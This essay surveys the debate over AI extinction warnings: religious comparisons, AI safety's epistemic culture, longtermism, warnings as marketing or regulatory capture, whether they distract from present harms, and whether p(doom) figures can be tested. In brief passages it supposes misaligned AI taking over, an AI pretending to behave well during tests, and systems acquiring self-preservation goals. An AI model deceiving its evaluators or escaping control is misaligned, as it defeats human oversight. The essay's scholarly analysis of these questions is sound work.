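The comparison with religion predates the acronym. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of believers into purified bodies fit to live there. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers disliked the limits of biological bodies and expected people to escape them by moving their minds into machines. In a later interview with AI and Faith, Geraci called this a "perfect match" with Protestant visions of history in particular.

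But the writers he had in mind were optimists. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, trace the movement mainly to Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to a "Mind Fire" of machine intelligence spreading across the universe. In a book excerpt published by ThePrint, Geraci says that most Hollywood "apocalypses" are misnamed, because they show the end of the world without the better one that believers expect to follow. By that standard, someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, with no better world to follow, is not an apocalyptic believer either.

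The full pattern fits those who expect a paradise if alignment succeeds. Torres finds many parallels with religion in this group's beliefs. A superintelligence resembles God if it goes well and a demon if it doesn't, and people who have their bodies frozen hope for a kind of resurrection. Many members also see themselves as something like an elect, believing that they are literally saving the world. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko added a counterpart to hell by suggesting that a future superintelligence might torment people who knew it was possible but didn't help build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, and some users pointed out how much it resembled Pascal's wager.

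The anthropologist Beth Singler extends the comparison to fear, arguing, in Geraci and Robinson's summary, that anxiety lies at the root of both the hopeful and the despairing visions of AI. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a "millenarian project", since its ultimate goal always seems to be in the future. That description no longer fits well, because Hinton and others have moved their forecasts to earlier dates as the systems improved, whereas a sect whose prophecy fails often postpones the date.

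Journalists use the comparison to religion more loosely. AP (2025) likened Hinton to "a modern-day prophet", which describes how he sounds and has little to do with why he is worried. Brennan rejects the criticism implied by the comparison in general, arguing that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if this makes a community a religion, there is nothing sinister about religion.

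*The credibility of apocalyptic claims* takes a more useful approach by comparing evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, all of whom have predicted disaster. It argues that religious narratives have led Ord to exaggerate the danger of AI relative to climate change. Whether or not that is fair to Ord, the comparison helps because climate scientists also warn of catastrophe and call on people to change their behaviour, yet their claims can be tested against measurements.

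### How the AI safety community produces knowledge

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, is about institutions and makes a more modest claim. It appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power, which Hendrix (2024) discusses with the issue's editors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning one with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and they examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

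Their opening example shows how the parts connect. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members posted on the same forums. The people who recruited the student also supply the reading and help judge what counts as good work. Money sped this up in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many of the organisations involved before the exchange went bankrupt.

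The study shows that the AI safety community has ways of reinforcing its own beliefs. It doesn't show that these are stronger than in other fields, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine any parallel community in depth. Particle physicists also recruit students, award prizes and read one another's work. Weaker correction from outside would set AI safety apart, and there is some reason to suspect it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, the field left behind the universities' problems and perhaps some of their strengths.

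AI safety experts agree with each other less than an outsider might guess. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of them about how human-level AI would arrive and what might go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them disputed the standard positions than the interviewer had expected. This is evidence against the claim that they share a single creed. It is weaker evidence about the basic premise that AI is dangerous, since people who doubt this seldom become AI safety experts.

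Peer review may not help much. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases for articles on AI and existential risk, found 233, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and hardly any discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. A considerable share of the papers tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. One supposed that an AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality.

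Those weaknesses are real, but they are mostly in other people's arguments. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but their review excluded them. Carlsmith's argument, for example, doesn't require AI to be conscious. The review also shows how critics can go wrong by treating Silicon Valley as one camp. Bareis and colleagues write that Thiel's and Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the "AI X-risk agenda" to the centre of US policy, but Andreessen thinks the risk is very low and has argued against slowing AI development.

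### Vast futures and tiny probabilities

The objection to longtermism starts from an expected-value calculation. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, then lowering the probability of extinction by one part in 10^40 saves 10^18 lives in expectation, which is more than a hundred million times the present population of the world. By this calculation, that reduction would be worth more than ending poverty, even though nobody could ever detect such a small change in probability.

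In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to this calculation on several grounds. It looks precise but depends on personal guesses about something that has never happened. It looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but it excludes rights that no benefit can outweigh. It also favours dangers that are easy to model. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights abuses could erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any large threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, yet longtermists pay it far less attention. They accept that future people matter and reject only the calculation.

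Müller and Spielkamp's account fits strong versions of longtermism well, but it fits the people who warn about AI less well. Their example is a 1% chance of extinction, which is serious even without counting future generations. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and the 10% that Hinton and Nanda have mentioned amounts to 800 million. Many people who warn of extinction reject longtermism and base their case on people now alive, including themselves and their children.

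Brennan adds that those who worry about AI generally expect it within decades and don't think the risk is tiny. Hardly anyone has changed their life because of a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers in these circles do discuss "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to justify something terrible, but they mostly treat it as a paradox to be solved. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, and gives climate change as an example. Ord puts the chance that it causes extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought this was the largest risk would have to consider grounding the world's aircraft. Longtermists don't campaign for that because they believe other risks are larger.

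Brennan goes too far in saying that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". It hardly affects how likely extinction is, but it does affect how much people should give up to avoid it. Someone who cares only about the living has a reason to hurry, because some living people will die waiting for medicines that AI might have discovered. To a strict longtermist, a fifty-year delay matters very little. Torres quotes Yudkowsky's reply to a question about how many people may die to prevent AGI, which was that there should be enough survivors for "a viable reproductive population", leaving a chance of "reaching the stars someday".

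Torres asks what such a person would rule out. Brennan answers that Yudkowsky was defending strikes under a hypothetical international treaty, and that governments have traded off the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. The question came up again in 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the accused man had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky as an influence. It also reports that AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and that Yudkowsky insisted "only law can prevent extinction".

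### When the origin of a belief matters

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) explains Yudkowsky's position as a confusion of the ordinary human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity". That might be accurate as psychology, but it leaves open whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers intended.

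Critics who call extinction warnings an ideology can be analyzed as ideological themselves. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's rhetoric to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and the coming of God's kingdom. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Midlane (2025) asked Torres about the purpose of a new podcast. Torres answered "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!" and then admitted that this was a bit grandiose. Neither point refutes the historical links in Gebru and Torres's paper.

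The origin of a belief does matter when people would hold it whatever the evidence. A smoke alarm that sounds all day is no evidence of a fire, although there may be one. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that AI is on course to cause a catastrophe. If a community would warn of catastrophe with 90% probability whether or not the danger was real, its warning should leave the listener at 5%. If it would warn with 90% probability when the danger was real and 30% when it was not, the listener should move to about 14%. Facts about how a community recruits and funds people help to estimate how likely it would be to warn if there were no danger. They are a reason to give the community's word less weight, but not to ignore an argument that the listener can check independently.

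Yudkowsky's history is some evidence that argument can change what people believe about extinction risk. He once wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but he came to fear it while keeping much of his transhumanism. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after seeing what neural networks could do.

The charge is stronger where the warnings seem to fit any test result. If an AI system misbehaves in a test, that is a sign of danger, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. Pretence is possible, but someone who treats the tests as evidence and raises their estimate of danger after bad behaviour must, by the rules of probability, lower it at least a little after good behaviour.

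### The same test for optimists

Several of the critics are at least as hard on AI optimists, who have their own story of salvation. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the astrophysicist Adam Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that he considers common among venture capitalists and technology executives, and sums up its promise as "Align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest." Müller and Spielkamp complain of technological determinism on both sides. They cite Altman's confidence that his company knows how to build AGI, and the prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI's benefits for the climate will far outweigh the energy it uses. They argue that people stop asking whether anyone wants AGI once they treat it as inevitable.

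Accelerationists do badly on the test of whether they would hold their view regardless of the danger. Torres reports Verdon as saying that he has no problem with superintelligence replacing humanity. Support from someone who would back AI even if it were going to end the human species is not evidence that it won't. Andreessen, by contrast, claims that the danger is small, and that claim could be wrong. But he also calls developing AI a "moral obligation", which gives him a motive to find the risks small, just as a person who has given up a career to prevent extinction has a motive to find them large.

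Another assumption is that people always keep technology under control. It has a reasonable basis in experience, since societies learned to manage electricity, aircraft and nuclear reactors. But they learned largely from accidents, so the record supports confidence only where people survive the first serious failure and can still correct the machine. Someone who ignores that condition can treat every incident as an early fault that will be fixed. An optimist could be reassured that people discovered the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI paused some of its work, while a pessimist could be alarmed that the break-in happened at all. Carlsmith named developments that would make him less worried, and accelerationists could likewise answer the charge of ideology by saying in advance what kind of accident would persuade them to slow down.

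## The view that extinction warnings sell AI and distract from present harms

Other critics focus more on who now profits from the fear of extinction than on its origins. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the journalist Kat Tenbarge wrote in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026) that apocalyptic announcements are a reliable way for the AI industry to "build market hype" and influence regulation. She wrote that everyone else, meanwhile, suffers from AI's pollution, fake nude images and disinformation.

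Tenbarge conflates three claims. The advertising claim is that warnings make AI look powerful and so attract customers and investors. The capture claim is that warnings lead governments to pass rules that large companies can afford to follow but small ones can't. The distraction claim is that they draw attention away from harms AI already does. Any of these could be true without the others, and all three could be true even if AI really might kill everyone.

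### Warnings as advertising

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". He points out that AI companies have spent enormous sums on a technology whose business model is still speculative, and that their investors need to believe it is the most powerful technology in history. Few claims make AI sound more powerful, he argues, than the claim that it could end civilisation, which also suggests that it can handle office tasks such as email.

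Richard Seymour makes a harsher version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, if a company says its app can read minds and a critic replies that mind-reading apps threaten privacy, the critic opposes the app but also spreads the claim that it works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to alarm about social media and biogenetics as well as AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related point in a KQED interview, describing AI's boosters and its doomers as flip sides of the same coin.

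The charge of "criti-hype" assumes that the seller is exaggerating. If the app really does read minds, the critic who warns about it is right. Seymour therefore has to show that the companies' claims are false. He argues that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. In his account, researchers speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict its output, then slip into treating those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This is the familiar objection that software doesn't want anything, which concerns how AI works, not how it is marketed. But a system can have effects without wanting anything, as a thermostat does when it turns on the boiler.

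The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, suspects that the warnings come more from vanity than from salesmanship. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things the rest of us can't understand, so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself. On this view, the builders think AI is dangerous because they think they are geniuses. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made the same accusation three years earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, though he disagrees with Ball on almost everything else about AI. He quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The example is odd, because the bomb was as dangerous as Oppenheimer feared.

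There is not much evidence that the advertising works. Serazio notes that the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause, came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction brought the money in. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.)

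The companies' own commercials are a better guide to what they think sells. Serazio studied more than seventy of them and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The ones he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. But they are aimed at consumers, and investors may want to hear something else.

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on a podcast that warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were feeding the public's dislike of AI. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), Baker worried that this was making business difficult for AI companies at a time when people around the country were opposing new data centres. Amodei answered that warnings were not the main cause and that the industry had failed to deliver on its promises. Baker and Serazio could both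 be right, since the same warning might excite a fund manager and frighten someone who lives next to a proposed data centre. Any argument that warnings are good for business therefore has to account for the public opposition they might cause.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the writer Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls the AI equivalent "doom trolling". The analogy shows how irresponsible the companies sound, but it doesn't support the claim that their warnings are advertising, because Ford would sell fewer trucks. Danger can only advertise a product if it comes from the same quality that makes the product worth buying. That is more plausible for AI than for trucks, because the ability to do a biologist's work makes an AI system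 both valuable and dangerous.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect it in AI: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who realise they don't understand AI ask for help from people who do, and many of those people work for the companies the law would cover.

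Andreessen's version of this argument is the best known. He borrows the economists' story of "Baptists and bootleggers", the two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was destroying society, while the bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who truly believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. He argues that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after reformers demanded that it deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says those banks are now much larger.

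Andreessen allows that this can happen "even when the Baptists are right", so his argument is about who will benefit from AI laws and doesn't bear on how dangerous AI is. He deals with the danger separately, mostly by saying that code has no motives and that the warnings can't be tested.

Andreessen also stretches the word "bootlegger" to cover anyone who receives a salary or grant to study AI's risks, and says such people are "paid to be doomers". The original bootleggers profited from the ban itself, whereas a university ethicist would get nothing from a cartel of AI companies. She might lose funding if everyone stopped worrying about AI, which is a reason to be a little wary of her, but oncologists would also lose funding if everyone stopped worrying about cancer. By such a loose standard, Andreessen is a bootlegger for the other side, because his firm invests in technology start-ups that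 regulation might burden.

The White House took up the argument in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had shared an essay in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him as blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things.

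A week later, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) gave a more specific answer. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also defended the company's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had voted down 99 to 1.

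This is a good reply when it comes to start-ups. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year by then, fourteen times the threshold, so the law it backed would impose costs on it but not on small rivals. The reply is weaker for mid-sized companies. If compliance cost every covered company $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and about 0.14% for Anthropic. Legislators can also repeal an exemption, and a company that helped write the rules will be well placed to influence later changes.

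Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the post, this time to argue against a regulatory agency for AI. He said any such agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues, and that models would wait for approval while China went ahead. Amodei said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He compares AI with the restaurant business, where big chains probably find it easier to comply with the rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 places to eat.

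Sacks has most reason to worry about rules that require approval before release, because a delay of several months can put a start-up out of business but only inconvenience a large company. A duty to publish a safety protocol is much less likely to have that effect. Whether a law favours large firms depends on details like these, which people can check without knowing what Amodei privately wants.

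### What a motive would predict

Many people who warn of extinction don't fit the claim that such warnings are meant to sell AI or shut out rivals. If that were the motive, those with the most to gain should warn loudest, and those with nothing to gain should mostly keep quiet. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before there were modern chatbots to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world.

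Some of the people with the most to gain from AI play down the warnings. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI investment pays for, dismissed Hinton's estimate as unscientific. Nick Clegg, when he was president of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about its future capabilities were speculative. His position is close to the distraction argument, but Meta was building AI itself and would have to comply with any law on advanced models.

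People outside the industry can have motives too, since professors who raise alarm get more invitations to speak than those who offer reassurance. Coxon certainly got attention. But a desire for attention doesn't explain why so many scientists with secure reputations chose this subject, and prominent sceptics also get invited.

Signing "Pacing the Frontier" is some evidence that AI company employees mean what they say, but weaker evidence than resigning. The signatories asked for tools that could slow down their own employers, even though a slowdown would probably reduce the value of their shares. But they gave up little by signing, as nobody has to slow down yet. A coordinated slowdown might even benefit the leading companies by making them harder to catch.

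Motive is a better predictor of the remedy that a speaker attaches to a warning. An AI company has a commercial reason to say that AI is dangerous and that careful people should therefore build it first. Seymour thinks this is how insiders reconcile a 10% chance of extinction with continuing to work on AI. He notes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. No AI company has a commercial reason to want the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. A listener should be more suspicious of a warning that ends with a case for the speaker's own company than of one that would put the speaker out of business.

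Extinction warnings can help sell AI even if everyone who gives them is sincere. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. People who think AI is dangerous but manageable are the most likely to found or join a company that promises to manage it, and the company grows if customers like that promise. The fear may still be well founded even if the company profits from it.

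### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was posing risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to answer it. A UK House of Lords committee took a milder view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

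Branko Marcetic makes the current version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He says people don't need to wait for a catastrophe because AI is already wreaking havoc across society. The magazine adds that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. That harm would come from hype, which an optimistic sales pitch could create as easily as a warning. Other writers on the American left see no need to choose between addressing present harms and taking extinction warnings seriously. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), published in *The Nation* the same month, tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

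Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out as premises. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The last step is that if it has these effects, it distracts from real harms. Swoboda and colleagues mainly object that critics of extinction warnings show these things happening alongside talk of extinction without showing that the talk caused them. They also question the last step, because more money for AI could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

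The best direct test of the distraction claim is a study of the public, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

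Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the average change among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
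|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first study, it made them slightly more worried about these harms. All the groups in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

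Only the −0.42 result favours the distraction claim. It just missed significance after correction (P = 0.051), which is too close to dismiss. But the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement, found a small change in the opposite direction. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 points, so a modest fall is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

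*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as settling the matter. It also observes that Hoes announced them with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom", which suggests that she wasn't trying to help the people who warn of it. But the experiments only measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. A survey respondent can easily worry about two things at once, but a legislature that spends a day on one subject can't spend that day on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the finding about right, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

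The evidence on legislators is thin and comes mostly from the United States, but it doesn't suggest that extinction dominates their discussion of AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The reports consistently gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they discussed briefly and vaguely. Present harms may well have received less attention as a result, but enthusiasm for AI would explain any such neglect at least as well as fear of extinction.

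Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. None had extinction in its title, though titles give only a rough idea of what was discussed in 15 hours of testimony. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach thinks they shaped what senators thought was possible, partly by making some kinds of regulation sound unworkable or even anti-American. This supports the complaint that executives dominate the debate, but gives less support to the idea that they do so by talking about extinction, because Leach focuses mainly on their stories about progress.

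Extinction warnings have attracted more money and political attention elsewhere. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists the international summit that the British government convened in 2023, more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a California bill aimed largely at existential risk. To call this a distraction, critics would have to show that the money and attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. That is plausible for the summit, because a prime minister can host only a few. It is less plausible for the money, because a donor who fears extinction might have given it to pandemic prevention or kept it.

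It is harder to judge whether extinction warnings take news space from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support the point that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential themes, but a count of such stories doesn't show what editors would have printed instead. Campaigners have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that extinction has failed to mobilise the public for long, while jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively. If they are right, someone who only wanted to prevent extinction might still do well to campaign about jobs.

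Even clear proof that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms wouldn't show that the diversion was a mistake, because that depends on how likely extinction is. A summit on extinction wastes ministers' time if the chance is one in a million. But if the chance is 10%, ministers have probably spent too little time on the risk, and critics who call it a distraction are drawing attention away from the larger danger.

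## Whether a probability of extinction can be tested

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Several critics objected more to the number than to the worry behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that people who hear such a figure from the head of a research team assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has ever seen AI cause an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, joked that anyone who finds the question too tangled can just make up a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the 10% "sounds scientific". She also restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, but 10% over a decade comes to only about 4% by 2030 if the yearly risk stays constant.

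### The case against using the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same objection at length two years earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

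Most risk estimates rely on past cases. An insurer prices a driver's policy by looking at accidents among similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition. In 2015, people could treat a possible Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

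Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters of AI risk have nothing comparable. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it will need as much as the human brain, but that assumption is far less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on loss of control.

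The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the forecast, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious connection with aliens. AI forecasters also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it close to zero.

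The alien comparison is a little unfair because the imagined forecaster offers no evidence, while Carlsmith offered a long report. However, the percentages in that report were still his own judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction to restrict people, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, because a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts. They don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise, or companies using them. They also doubt that the numbers are very informative. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower.

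### Why people use a number anyway

Liron Shapira replied within a fortnight on his podcast, Doom Debates. In the episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), he accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief that people revise as evidence arrives. This misses the point, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object that nothing ties these particular numbers to the world. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that Bayesian reasoning alone can't do this, because it requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. A person can meet that requirement by giving extinction 10% and survival 90%, or 0.001% and 99.999%.

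*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) offers a better reply. Hickman, who was a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, points out that people who refuse to give numbers still make claims about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. One of their own readers similarly objected that if the risk cannot be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

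Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. The principle is reasonable, but an official who follows it and does nothing is still betting that the risk is low enough to accept.

People usually want a probability of extinction for an expected-value calculation. Gowers, for example, says that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The 0.1% is the weak point, because nobody knows how much a new mathematical institute would change the risk, and that is probably harder to estimate than the risk itself.

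Still, a rough range is enough for some decisions. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save, in expectation, 80 million lives if the risk is 10%, 800,000 if it is 0.1%, and 800 if it is one in a million. A cheap measure, such as making companies report serious accidents, looks worthwhile at either 10% or 0.1%. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might be justified at 10% but not at 0.1%. So the unreliability of the numbers matters most for drastic policies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

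Another reader of their essay raised a problem for both sides, which is that a low p(doom) may mean either that the speaker thinks AI is safe or that the speaker expects people to work hard on making it safe. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and everyone was sure that governments would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection mission. People could at least calculate what the asteroid would do if nobody acted, whereas it is hard even to say what doing nothing about AI would mean, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that works.

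### What survival would show

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Hickman recalls that the site's combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, so those forecasts score about 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09. A score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but luck tends to even out over many questions.

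Suppose forecaster A gives a 10% probability that AI causes human extinction within ten years, and forecaster B gives 0.1%. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, in which case A scores 0.1² = 0.01 and B scores 0.001² = 0.000001. B's score is better, but both are excellent because both forecasters thought survival was likely. A gave it 90% and B gave it 99.9%, so the evidence favours B by a factor of only 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. An observer who was undecided between them, at 50% each, should then be about 53% confident in B.

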